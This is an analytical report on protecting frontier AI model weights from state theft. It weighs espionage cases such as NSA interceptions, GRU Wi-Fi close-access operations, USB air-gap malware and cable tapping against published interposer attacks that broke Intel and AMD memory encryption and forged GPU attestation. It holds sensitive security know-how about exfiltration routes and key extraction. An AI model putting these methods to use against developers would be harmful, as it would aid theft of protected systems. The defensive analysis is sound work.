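The old devices can be a misleading guide to how hard it is to transmit stolen model weights. A typist striking five keys a second would have given a GUNMAN device 20 bits a second to send, and at that rate two terabytes of weights would take about 25,000 years. A modern mobile modem at 50 megabits a second could send them in under four days, if the implant could read the weights and no shielding blocked the signal.

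The NSA also sends people to carry out operations in person. The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) describes a programme called Target Exploitation, or TAREX, whose staff carried out clandestine close-access operations around the world, including work on supply chains and hardware implants. A guide from 2012 lists posts in Beijing, South Korea and Germany, and all three countries have large makers of telecommunications equipment. A briefing from 2004 also mentions NSA personnel "under cover" in connection with particular companies. It is unclear whether they worked at the companies or only visited under a false pretext, and whether the companies were American.

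These documents show that a leading intelligence agency kept staff and workshops for this work over many years, but not how often the operations succeeded. The head of a team that carried out the interceptions also wrote the newsletter, and had reason to praise them to colleagues.

### Carrying data across an air gap

Isolated networks still have to exchange data with the outside world, and people often do this with USB drives. In 2008 a worm called Agent.btz spread through classified and unclassified US military networks. In 2010 William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put it on a drive, which someone plugged into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. The Pentagon spent nearly a year removing the worm, according to Guri (2018). Some researchers attribute the worm to the Russian group Turla, but others are not convinced.

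Stuxnet, which most researchers attribute to the US and Israel, reached the isolated control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and damaged its centrifuges. In 2019 Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News that Dutch intelligence had recruited an engineer who entered the plant as a mechanic. He either installed an early version himself or got it onto a drive that someone else carried in. When he no longer had access, the attackers infected the computers of Iranian contractors, who carried later versions inside. The case is evidence only that states can get malware into an isolated facility, because sabotage didn't require the attackers to bring large files out, as stealing model weights would.

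The Slovak security firm ESET (2021) examined 15 years of malware frameworks (sets of malicious programs that work together) for attacking air-gapped networks, covering all 17 that were publicly known. All 17 were for espionage and used USB drives to move data across the gap.

ESET divides the frameworks into two kinds. In most, which it calls "connected", the attacker works remotely, first infecting an ordinary computer in the organisation, often through an email. The malware waits for an employee to insert a drive. The employee unknowingly carries the malware on the drive to the isolated network, where it collects files, and later brings the drive back to a connected computer, which sends the files to the attacker. The rarer "offline" frameworks involve no connected computer, so they need an agent or accomplice on site. Three of the 17 frameworks are known only from Vault 7, the leak of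 CIA documents that Joshua Schulte stole.

So even an air gap doesn't always force a state to send somebody, though it does make the attack harder. About half of the frameworks could only carry data out, so the attacker couldn't send new instructions once the malware was inside. ESET researcher Matías Porolli, discussing the espionage group GoldenJackal, said in TechFinitive's *GoldenJackal attacks prove that air-gapped security still isn’t enough* that breaching an isolated network takes far more resources than breaching a connected one. The group, whose allegiance is unknown, stole data from isolated European government systems at least three times, TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reported in 2024. Its tools also relied on USB drives.

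Weights are harder to steal this way than documents. Malware would need at least 32 trips to remove two terabytes on a 64-gigabyte drive that an employee carries back and forth. A larger drive would need fewer trips, but the employee might well notice that it was full. A developer can also do without USB drives in a weight enclave more easily than a ministry can in its offices. ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports as the surest protection, and cleaning every drive before use where the ports have to stay.

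None of the frameworks used the covert signals (sound, heat, radio emissions) that researchers have shown can cross an air gap in the laboratory. ESET therefore advises defenders to deal with USB drives before these channels. The finding is a good argument against making TEMPEST protection the first priority, at least for malware on ordinary computers. It is weaker evidence about planted transmitters like those in the typewriters, which ESET's study did not cover. ESET also learns of new malware mainly from computers that report back to it, which isolated computers don't do, so some frameworks may remain undiscovered.

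All 17 frameworks attacked Windows, whereas AI clusters mostly run Linux. This difference offers little protection against an OC5 attacker, who could pay for a Linux version.

### Getting close without going inside

The most direct evidence that states send people on site when remote hacking fails comes from operations by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking and Related Influence* (2018), GRU hackers first tried to break into anti-doping organisations from Russia. If they could not get a password, or the account they got lacked the right access, a team travelled to the target's location and attacked through nearby wireless networks.

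In August 2016 two officers went to Rio de Janeiro during the Olympics and obtained an official's login for the World Anti-Doping Agency's database. A US anti-doping official who worked over hotel Wi-Fi in Rio also lost control of an email account. The next month the officers went to Lausanne and attacked a Canadian official's laptop through a conference hotel's Wi-Fi. Their colleagues then used the official's password to get into the organisation's network in Canada. No court has tested these charges, but the Dutch authorities later seized equipment whose records matched the dates of the Lausanne attack.

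In April 2018, four foreign intelligence officers came to The Hague to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), one of whose laboratories was analysing the substance from a poisoning in Britain. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* (2018), they parked a rented car at the hotel next door, with its boot facing the OPCW building and an antenna under a jacket. The car never crossed the OPCW's boundary. Dutch military intelligence had noticed the men the day after they landed, during its regular counter-intelligence work. Information from a partner service then helped it establish that they were preparing a close-access hack, and it stopped them and seized their equipment on the afternoon they switched it on.

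By 2022 the same GRU hacking group, known as APT28, had found a way to break into a target's Wi-Fi without travelling. SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack* describes a break-in, investigated by the security firm Volexity, at an organisation in Washington, D.C., that worked on Ukraine. The hackers had guessed employees' passwords but could not use them over the internet, because the login also required a second proof of identity, which the organisation's Wi-Fi did not. So they hacked a company across the street and used a computer there that had both a wired connection and a Wi-Fi adapter to join the target's wireless network. They had also compromised a third organisation nearby.

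Volexity describes this as effectively a close-access operation without the risk of arrest. In the attack-cost model, it lowers *e*, the cost of getting a device near the target, because the neighbours had already bought and installed one. A developer that rents space in a shared commercial data center has many neighbours, while one with its own campus may have none within range. Keeping Wi-Fi off every network that leads to the weights would still be cheaper than having a campus.

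Agencies can also tap a target's cables outside its buildings. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ were copying traffic from the private cables between Google's data centers, in a program called MUSCULAR. They did this outside the US, with the help of a telecommunications provider. Google encrypted traffic between its users and its servers, but had not finished encrypting traffic between its data centers. It sped up that work, and in March 2014 announced that every Gmail message was encrypted as it moved between them.

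Guards at Google's buildings could not have prevented the tapping. For model weights, tapping is perhaps the most worrying of the known methods, because the size of the files is no obstacle. Over an unencrypted link running at 100 gigabits a second, a two-terabyte model would pass the tap in less than three minutes. Encryption is the obvious defense, and Google's experience suggests that a large company can apply it within months. The SL5 draft leaves open whether encryption would hold against a state for as long as the weights stay valuable.

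### How the agencies gained proximity

The table sorts these operations by how the attacker got close, and adds two older ones. In 1999 US investigators found a listening device in a State Department conference room and arrested a Russian diplomat who had been monitoring it from outside. In a 2012 Smithsonian magazine article, the journalist David Wise described how CIA teams had broken into foreign embassies to copy secret codes.

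| Target | Why remote access was not enough | How the attacker got close | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ambassador's residence, Moscow, 1945–52 | Conversations, with no network to attack | Delivery: a gift | Refusing or x-raying gifts |
| US missions in Moscow and Leningrad, 1976–84 | Typewriters had no network connection | Delivery, probably through Soviet customs | Tamper-evident shipping; radio shielding |
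| New US embassy building, Moscow, from 1979 | Conversations and office equipment | Construction | Trusted builders and materials |
| Foreign embassies, by the CIA | Codes kept in locked rooms | Break-in | Alarms, guards and better safes |
| State Department, Washington, 1999 | Conversations | Unknown person indoors; officer nearby | Escorts and device sweeps |
| US Central Command, 2008 | Classified networks were isolated | USB drive, carried in by a member of staff | Disabled ports |
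| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | Control systems were isolated | Recruited person, then contractors | Escorts; control of drives |
| Syrian telecommunications company, by 2010 | Hard to enter over the internet | Delivery | Inspection; tamper-evident shipping |
| Segregated telephone network, by 2013 | Separate from other networks | Delivery | Secret orders; tamper-evident shipping |
| Links between Google's data centers, 2013 | Users' connections were encrypted | Tap on a cable outside the sites | Encryption between sites |
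| Anti-doping officials, 2016 | Passwords missing or too limited | Nearby position: hotel Wi-Fi | A second login step; safer rules for travel |
| OPCW, The Hague, 2018 | Not public | Nearby position: a car park | Wired networks; counter-intelligence did stop it |
| Organisation in Washington, 2022 | Login needed a second proof of identity | Nearby position: a neighbour's computer | The same second proof for Wi-Fi |
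| European government systems, reported 2024 | Systems were isolated | USB drive | Disabled ports; cleaning drives |

The second column supports the foundational view. In nearly every case where the reason is known, the attacker got close because the information was not on a reachable network, or because a network defence had worked. The anti-doping cases are the clearest, since the same agency first tried the same kind of target remotely. But the table doesn't show how often a failed hack leads to a trip. The indictment describes the times officers travelled, and there may have been many others when they gave up or found an easier target with the same information.

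The third column gives much less support to the case for campus fences. Only the CIA's burglaries clearly involved getting past a perimeter by stealth or force. In the other operations, the device came in with a delivery, a builder or someone allowed inside, or the attacker stayed outside. Embassies are also probably easier to burgle than an AI campus, because they are smaller and may be nearly empty at night, whereas a large data center has staff and guards around the clock.

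As with thefts, the public record leaves out operations that nobody discovered. It could be missing successful break-ins in particular, because a good burglar leaves no trace, while a bugged typewriter can be found later. The head of the communication center at the Moscow embassy, who lived outside the American compound, used to come home to find his freezer unplugged and shirts missing. Soviet agents were presumably entering his flat, and may have wanted him to notice, but this is weak evidence about whether they could have broken into the embassy itself.

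A fence can also help by creating distance. If the OPCW's boundary had been several hundred metres from its offices, the officers would have needed a much better antenna or a different plan. The same applies to the listening post that received the typewriter signals. Shielding gives the same protection without the extra land, and would also have blocked the bug at the State Department. On this record, a developer should first take the cheap measures of disabling ports, removing Wi-Fi, controlling deliveries and escorting visitors, and then spend any construction money on shielded rooms before a stronger outer fence.

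### What it costs a state to get close

Remote hacking is still far more common than close access. Der Spiegel reported that the NSA expected to have infiltrated about 85,000 computers by the end of 2013, and that its hackers had broken into the large majority of them over the internet, according to an extract in MacDailyNews (2013). This is perhaps the best single figure against the view that physical protection is the binding constraint, because it comes from the budget of an agency that was also very good at close access.

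But the figure covers every kind of target, including many that were poorly defended. Even if only 1% of the implants had required someone to handle the hardware, that would be 850 computers. The share was presumably higher for the hardest targets, since the NSA's newsletter recommends interception specifically for those.

Close access is hard to scale because each operation needs people in a particular place. To intercept one shipment, the NSA needed technicians, remote operations staff, partner agencies and advance knowledge of what the target had ordered. The attempt in The Hague took four officers several days and failed. These are serious obstacles for an OC4 team with one year to work, but an OC5 operation to steal one particular model from one developer doesn't need to be repeated across many targets.

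A close-access team that is caught can expose more than the operation it was running. When the Dutch stopped the GRU team, they recovered a laptop that had been used in Brazil, Switzerland and Malaysia, a taxi receipt for a ride from the back entrance of a GRU barracks, and train tickets for the next operation, against a Swiss laboratory. They then published the men's names and photographs, and the US charged all four and three colleagues. A hacker who loses access to a server in another country seldom reveals this much.

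The officers themselves suffered less. They had diplomatic passports, and the Netherlands expelled them the same day. Wired reported in 2023 that one of them, Evgenii Serebriakov, had since taken command of Sandworm, another GRU hacking unit. If so, his superiors did not regard the failure in The Hague as a disaster, and a developer can't count on embarrassment to deter the GRU.

Russia has also started to use more expendable agents. In 2025 a London court convicted members of a group of Bulgarians who had spied for Russia and planned, among other things, to intercept phone signals outside a US base in Germany. Their leader was sentenced to more than ten years. That September, Dutch police arrested two 17-year-olds on suspicion of helping hackers linked to Russia. The hackers had reportedly recruited them over Telegram, and one had allegedly carried a device for detecting Wi-Fi networks past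 Europol, Eurojust and the Canadian embassy in The Hague.

An agency can hire a teenager with a Wi-Fi device for very little money, and his arrest reveals little about the agency. He can walk past a building, but he can't choose the right rack or install a well-hidden implant in a server. Amateurs therefore make it cheaper to exploit a carelessly secured wireless network, but not much cheaper to reach an isolated enclave. A state still needs a trained officer or someone with a job on the site to do that.

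### Moscow and American soil

The typewriter operation had advantages that no foreign service would have at a data center in Texas or Virginia. Soviet officials controlled the customs sheds, the embassy's electricity and the police outside. When the NSA replaced the embassy's equipment, Soviet officials turned off the lift, and the Americans had to carry most of the new equipment, which weighed about ten tons, by hand. No one on the Soviet side risked arrest, so they could keep improving the devices for eight years. A foreign officer who tried this in the US would have to evade the FBI, and without diplomatic immunity he would face prison if caught.

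The State Department bug shows that this barrier is not absolute. Somebody planted a device inside a guarded government building in the American capital, and the diplomat who monitored it had immunity, so the US could only expel him. But an embassy officer who can easily explain being in central Washington has much less reason to regularly spend time beside a server campus several hours' drive from the nearest consulate. Guards who know what to look for might report him within days.

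The other attacks on American organisations in the table suggest how a state can avoid the problem. The GRU reached a US anti-doping official in Brazil, and it reached the organisation in Washington from Russia. US Central Command's infection also began abroad. A developer's staff travel too. In a hotel, a laptop that can administer the weights is as exposed as the anti-doping officials' laptops were, and guarding the developer's campus does not protect it.

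Hardware is exposed in a similar way. A 2011 Defense Department strategy obtained by The Intercept warned that US reliance on foreign factories gave other countries opportunities to tamper with equipment during design, manufacture, service, distribution and disposal. Data centers use many components that are made in China or pass through it. Chinese intelligence would control customs and transport there, as Soviet intelligence did for the typewriters, and its officers could tamper with the components just as safely. They would still have to get data out of an isolated network in the US.

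Hardened buildings are more valuable when a developer operates outside friendly territory. An American company that ran its models in a country whose government wanted them would need all of trusted builders, sealed shipments, shielding and its own guards, much as the US embassy in Moscow did. It would also have less power than the US government to insist on these protections.

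## What laboratory attacks on hardware show

The claim that physical access undermines every other control implies that *r*, the cost of the work that remains once a thief has reached the hardware, is low. In the attack-cost examples, *r* had an invented value of 10 units, or $1 million. Since 2024 researchers have broken the memory protections of the main server processors with equipment costing $1,000 or less, which suggests that *r* can be very low. But they mostly sought cryptographic keys a few dozen bytes long, whereas a thief who wants a frontier model needs terabytes of data.

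### Where the weights are readable

A server that runs a model loads the weights from storage into its main memory, called host memory. It then sends them over a link called PCIe to accelerator chips, which do most of the arithmetic and are usually NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs). A frontier model is too large for one GPU, so each GPU keeps part of it in its own memory and exchanges data with the others over faster links called NVLink.

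A developer can encrypt the weights at every stage except when a GPU is using them. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that a GPU needs its code and data in plaintext in its own memory while it works. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes obscuring how the weights are laid out in that memory, says they are left unencrypted there because the GPU reads them on every pass through the model, and decrypting them each time would slow it down too much. It also reports that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs control which programs can read GPU memory but do not encrypt its contents.

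*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states the opposite about Blackwell's memory, but its researchers could not test the claim because no cloud provider then offered Blackwell GPUs in the relevant mode. The later paper is therefore probably right. In either case, the processing cores need unencrypted numbers to compute.

| Where the weights are | Protection available | What someone holding the hardware could read |
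|---|---|---|
| Storage | Disk encryption | Nothing useful without the key |
| Host memory | Encryption by the main processor | Encrypted data, which attackers have partly broken |
| PCIe link | Encryption in confidential mode | Encrypted data |
| NVLink | Encryption on Blackwell; on Hopper's H100, secure traffic has to go through the host instead | Unencrypted traffic, if the developer uses an unprotected link |
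| GPU memory | Access control only | The weights, but only from inside the chip package |

GPU memory is sealed in the same package as the processor, while host memory is on plug-in modules that anyone who opens the server can reach. The cheap attacks have therefore been on host memory, although the readable weights are in the GPU.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing protects a program from the people who run the machine it is on. The main processor creates confidential virtual machines, which are simulated computers whose memory the administrator can't read. It gives each one a temporary key that stays on the chip, and uses the key to encrypt data going out to the memory modules and decrypt it when it returns. Chip makers call the protected area a trusted execution environment, or TEE.

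A GPU extends this protection to its own memory. Gu and colleagues describe how software in the confidential virtual machine agrees on a secret with the GPU, and both derive encryption keys from it. The software encrypts the weights and leaves them in a shared area that the administrator can see. The GPU then copies them into a protected region of its memory and decrypts them there. According to ACM Queue, firewalls on the chip stop the main processor and neighbouring GPUs from reading that region.

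A developer also needs to know that it is sending the weights to a genuine machine with these features turned on. The machine proves this through attestation. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into every GPU during manufacturing. On request, the GPU signs a report on the firmware it has loaded, using a key derived from that secret. The verifier checks the signature against NVIDIA's certificates, then compares the report with a list of approved firmware. A developer could release the key that decrypts the weights only to machines that pass. A thief who obtains a valid signing key can make any machine appear to pass.

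Gu and colleagues tested the confidential mode of an H100. They read every control register that the host can address and found that 99.78% returned zero in this mode, while 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA has not published what all of these do. The GPU encrypted the contents of the commands it exchanged with its driver but left much of the accompanying information readable, so a hostile administrator could track commands and perhaps reorder or repeat some of them. The researchers did not report recovering any weights this way. However, a developer's weights would travel along the path that ordinary GPU programs use, which the researchers could not judge because NVIDIA keeps the software for it closed.

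### What the makers promise

Thiergart and colleagues say that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, which is plainly true of the main processors. Intel says that when an attacker has physical access, its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) puts physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP, AMD's version of the technology.

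NVIDIA promises more protection for its GPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, its threat model includes an attacker who taps the PCIe link, replaces the firmware or pulls out the GPU. It excludes one who opens the chip package to probe the wiring or memory inside, which is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. However, the GPUs' confidential mode requires an Intel or AMD processor with its own confidential computing features (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). An attacker can therefore target the processor, whose maker promises much less protection.

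### The attacks on memory

The recent attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. A passive interposer records the encrypted traffic, and an active one also interferes with it, for example by making two addresses lead to the same place in memory.

This kind of attack used to look expensive. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) monitored the memory traffic of a processor running SGX, Intel's older form of confidential computing. They could not read the encrypted data, but the pattern of memory addresses leaked confidential information from a spell-checker and a database. Later researchers cited a cost of about $170,000 for such a setup. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a setup for under $1,000 using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

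| Attack | Hardware | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD | About $10 | A way past AMD's memory protections, which AMD then patched |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Read and write access to memory that SGX protects |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon, DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A machine's attestation key |
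| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel fifth-generation Xeon and AMD Zen 5, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

After Intel and AMD had issued fixes for BadRAM, researchers at KU Leuven and two British universities developed Battering RAM. It redirects addresses only after the server has started, so the start-up checks in those fixes don't detect it.

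WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text until the key changes (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). An observer who knows what a program is likely to write can therefore learn what each encrypted value stands for and recognise it when it recurs. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption with every write, but Chuang and colleagues note that those chips could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version handles up to a terabyte.

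These attacks required control of the server's software as well as a cheap device. Chuang and colleagues could watch only one memory channel, on a machine that needed at least 16 for Intel's protections to work. They had to modify the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel and to control the timing of the protected program. A technician who fitted the same device in a weight enclave would also need administrator rights on that server, or an accomplice with those rights. Installing the device would normally require switching the server off. Monitoring should detect the shutdown, but technicians routinely switch off servers for legitimate repairs.

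The attack takes long enough that it suits a technician much better than a burglar. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key took up to 45 minutes in the WireTap study. The SL5 draft, following ICD 705, calls for guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes if secrets are accessible in the open, or 15 if they are locked in approved containers. A burglar who set off the alarm on his way in would be caught before he finished. An escort would stop a technician only if the escort knew what a memory module should look like.

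### What the makers replied

The chip makers did not dispute the results. SecurityWeek described them as apparently unconcerned by Battering RAM because it needs physical access. Intel said it would not issue a formal vulnerability notice for Battering RAM or WireTap, though it recommended an integrity-checking mode on newer processors that gives extra protection against redirected addresses. Intel's response to the TEE.fail attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), listed three affected processor generations, including the then-current Xeon 6, and repeated that such attacks were out of scope. AMD said it did not plan any mitigations.

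Intel also advised anyone who relies on a machine to find out how well it is physically protected. This supports the foundational view more directly than the attacks do, because it means the makers' defence against someone with an interposer is to keep that person away from the machine. *TEE Anchor* likewise notes that machines in tightly guarded data centers are better protected against these attacks.

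But some attacks on the same protections don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. If a hacker can break attestation remotely, the sceptic can argue that the weakness is in the chip and that guarding the server blocks only one way to exploit it. However, manufacturers can sometimes fix software flaws with an update, while Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not fix the memory encryption in its current processors.

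### From a broken protection to a stolen model

People who cite these studies sometimes conflate three achievements: defeating one protection on a machine, obtaining a key or false attestation that works elsewhere, and copying the weights from a running cluster.

Researchers with the hardware in their possession have defeated protections on both Intel and AMD processors, and on both older and current memory.

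Researchers have also shown that the damage can spread to other machines. With an attestation key from one fully updated Intel server, Chuang and colleagues could sign reports for machines that had no protection. They passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. They then ran a language-model application on GPUs without any confidential computing. The person relying on the attestation would have believed the data was protected.

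How much this matters to an AI developer depends on whether it controls the machines. Chuang and colleagues mention that some organisations now accept only specific processors that they know are in secure locations. A developer with its own campus can do the same, so a key extracted from a thief's own server would be useless. This defence is harder to apply when outside organisations run the model on their own premises. If one of them is dishonest or a foreign intelligence service has infiltrated it, the attacker may have unlimited time with a machine on the approved list.

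None of these studies demonstrates the theft of terabytes of weights from a running cluster. The passive attacks would be particularly hard to adapt for this, because they work best on data with few possible values, whose encrypted forms the observer can recognise. Intel's processors encrypt memory in blocks of 16 bytes, each of which would hold eight two-byte weights. A two-terabyte model would fill 125 billion blocks, most of them containing combinations the thief had never seen. The same eight weights would also be encrypted differently at each address.

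Battering RAM is closer to what a thief would need, because it let the researchers read protected memory directly. But it worked on DDR4, and Intel's integrity mode partly protects newer processors against it. No published attack in this group combines direct reading with the DDR5 memory in current servers. Relying on this gap for long would be unwise, because DDR5 was a barrier to interposers until Chuang and colleagues got past it, and an OC5 operation could hire many more engineers than a university can.

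In work from 2020 and 2021 cited by Gu and colleagues, researchers reconstructed deep learning models by watching unencrypted memory and PCIe traffic. Those models were far smaller than frontier models, but a PCIe link has ample capacity for a large model, whose weights must cross it whenever a server loads them from storage. A developer that has a confidential computing system but leaves it off to save trouble may therefore be exposed to attacks that encryption would make much harder.

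### How a small key can unlock a large file

Stealing keys can be harmful even though they are not weights, because encryption weakens the protection that the weights get from their size. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the model needs only the key, which is typically 256 bits long. With output limited to one megabit per second, a two-terabyte model would take six months to transfer, but the key would take a fraction of a millisecond.

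A thief might get an encrypted copy of the weights more easily than a readable one. Under the SL5 draft, developers would move large amounts of data between weight enclaves on encrypted drives, and couriers may take less care with a drive if they believe its contents are unreadable. The interposer studies show that someone with access to a server can sometimes recover keys while the server is using them, so a thief who already had the drive could read terabytes of data after recovering a few dozen bytes. The thief would still need the key for that particular drive, and the developer could use a new key for each journey.

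This also affects how well the cost of the equipment predicts *r*. In the attack-cost model, $1,000 is a hundredth of a unit, and most of the cost is labour. If the six people behind TEE.fail had each worked on it for a year, at $200,000 each, the project would have cost $1.2 million, or 12 units. That is close to the invented value of 10, and the cost should be lower for a team that can start from their published work. So *r* is probably small compared with an OC4 budget of 100 units for a thief who needs only a key. No published attack provides a basis for estimating *r* for a thief who needs to read the whole model out of the GPUs.

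The experts RAND surveyed in 2024 may have been too optimistic in giving a standard state operation only a 20–40% chance of penetrating physical hardware security. A few academics have since defeated the memory encryption in the latest servers for the price of a laptop. The estimate may still be reasonable for purpose-built tamper-resistant devices, which the academics did not test.

### Reading a GPU from its emissions

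An attacker may be able to pick up a GPU's electromagnetic emissions without opening the machine. In a 2022 study cited by Gu and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues recorded emissions from GPUs in ordinary computers several metres away. They could work out which website a person was visiting and the timing of the person's keystrokes. That is very little data, since identifying one website out of a thousand conveys about ten bits.

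In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horváth and colleagues recovered weights from image-recognition networks on an NVIDIA Jetson, a small board for devices such as robots. They needed a probe close to the chip and recordings of many runs. A data center GPU performs many more calculations at once, which should make it harder to isolate the signal of any single weight, and a frontier model has far more weights to recover.

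The low data rate is a more fundamental obstacle. At 1,000 useful bits a second, an attacker outside the server hall would need about 500 years to extract a two-terabyte model, but only about a quarter of a second to extract a 256-bit key. Any danger that emissions pose to model weights is therefore mainly that they might reveal a key or a password. This weakens the case for shielding against eavesdropping on the weights themselves, but not against a planted transmitter, which can send data much faster.

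### Designs that would make access less useful

The SL5 draft acknowledges that current hardware is inadequate and describes a better accelerator. Data would arrive encrypted, and the accelerator would decrypt it internally and re-encrypt it before the host could see it. Its keys would stay in a dedicated part of the chip that the host can't read. The accelerator, rather than the main processor, would control access to its memory. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Blackwell falls short here because its memory isolation and its checks on code depend on the main processor's protections.

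Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for AI accelerators, removes that dependence. The accelerator isolates its own memory, and the developer doesn't have to trust the main processor. If the design works as intended, an interposer on host memory would reveal only encrypted weights, even if it defeated the processor's encryption. Ascend-CC also checks that the accelerator carries out operations in an approved order, which is meant to stop a hostile host from extracting the weights by combining permitted operations that are harmless individually. The SL5 draft instead suggests allowing only large blocks of code that the developer has verified cannot leak data in any combination, which would need less help from the chip maker. It isn't clear whether either approach is practical for training and for researchers' more experimental work with weights.

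Encrypting the links between accelerators is further along. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends confidential computing to an entire rack at close to normal speed. NVIDIA also reports minimal slowdown from confidential computing on Blackwell, in its own tests with the language model Qwen 3.5. If these vendor claims hold up, performance will no longer be a good reason to leave the links unencrypted. Link encryption is especially useful in training, because systems that split a model between GPUs often send the weights themselves across the links at every step.

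None of this protects the readable weights inside the accelerator from someone who opens it. The SL5 draft therefore calls for tamper protection wherever sensitive data exists in plaintext, including the processing cores and memory, and suggests that the chip could erase its data when it detects an attack. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in small sealed modules that do this. An AI accelerator is harder to seal because it produces a lot of heat and technicians need to replace failed parts. A bank can restore a key erased by a false alarm if it has a backup, but false alarms across thousands of accelerators could repeatedly interrupt a training run. A developer could instead put a tamper-responding enclosure around a whole rack, but that would be close to building a very small hardened room.

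Splitting a model across devices, known as sharding, gives some protection without new hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them, and a thief who read one would get 4% of the weights. If each attempt to open a chip had a 90% chance of success, his chance of opening all 25 on the first try would be about 7%. But developers usually run many copies of a model, so he could replace a missing part from another copy. Developers shard models because one GPU can't hold them, not for security, and the parts may all be in the same rack. The stored files also contain the complete model. Sharding would be a serious obstacle only if the developer also encrypted those files and kept the keys out of reach.

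### Whether better chips could replace walls

An accelerator that met all these requirements would protect weights better than the tamper-resistant hardware in the attack-cost example, which a technician bypassed by attaching a radio to the isolated network. If readable weights never left the accelerator, a radio, a stolen drive or a tapped cable would yield only encrypted data, unless the thief could also get the accelerator to run code that released the weights. Escorts and searches would still guard against mistakes in the accelerator's design, but a developer would have much less reason to pay for thick walls.

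No developer can buy such an accelerator today. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes was not realistic in 2026, even for the known memory attacks, which are a much smaller problem. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for their target date of 2028 or 2029. They warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that developers have to influence a chip while its maker is still designing it. If a maker agreed to the requirements now and needed three years to deliver, the chips would arrive in late 2029, and outside researchers would then need time to try to break them.

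A secure building may take just as long, but the developer can order one without persuading NVIDIA to change its products, and can inspect the result. NVIDIA had not published detailed specifications for the H100, so Gu and colleagues had to work out how its protections operate from patents and experiments. A developer that relied on the chips instead of a building would be trusting a design it could not fully examine, from a maker that might still decline to promise protection against the most capable physical attackers.

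Better chips would also make their maker a more valuable target. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker who modifies a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. The accelerator would also accept any firmware with the maker's signature, so a state that stole the signing key could turn off the protections without opening any chip packages. In the attack-cost model, raising *r* far enough would make *s*, the cost of going through a supplier, the lowest cost.

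## What site inspections and data center designs show

Until better chips arrive, a developer has to rely on the building and the people who control it. In November 2024, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI toured a data center with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals to judge how well it would withstand an attack by a state. Harris and Harris (2025) describe the visit in *America's Superintelligence Project*, which also draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. The Harrises consider today's sites highly vulnerable to theft and sabotage, and doubt that anyone can retrofit them.

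The site housed AI clusters for an unnamed, very large cloud company, and the brothers blacked out much of their account before publication. The team went in with permission and asked questions, such as who made the fire alarms and which company built the facility. The team found the site's security uneven. A visitor would have struggled to photograph the server halls, but could easily have done something else that the brothers redacted. The published account doesn't describe an attempted break-in, so the visit shows what experienced attackers thought they could do at one site.

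### Gladstone's evidence of theft

The brothers told TIME that officials and data center operators had described a successful attack on an AI data center belonging to a top US technology company, in which the attacker stole intellectual property. They did not identify the company, the attacker or the method. "Intellectual property" could mean model weights, source code or a customer's files, and the attacker may have stolen it over the network. So even if the story is accurate, it doesn't support either view of physical protection.

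Harris and Harris also repeat a claim from their earlier research that, according to insiders at AI companies, states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. This would be extremely important if true, because nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft. But the insiders are anonymous, and Harris and Harris give no example. One researcher told them of a running joke that his company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of it, but this shows only that staff suspected spying.

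The weakness they describe most fully is digital. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two software vulnerabilities that he said went unaddressed for months. One gave access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights off the servers undetected. OpenAI told TIME that the claims appeared outdated and did not reflect its current security. If the researcher was right, better guards would not have fixed either vulnerability, so the best-described theft risk in a report that calls for new, hardened data centers supports those who doubt that physical protection is the binding constraint.

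Harris and Harris also think it plausible that some states can read weights from a machine's emissions under certain conditions. Published research on emissions suggests that the data rate is far too low, but the brothers redacted most of their reasons for disagreeing. They share only one indication, a live demonstration in which attackers worked out a small model's architecture from the power its hardware used. An architecture description can fit on a page, so this is very weak evidence that anyone could recover terabytes of weights the same way. A state may have a much better secret method, but outsiders can't check.

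### Gladstone's evidence of sabotage

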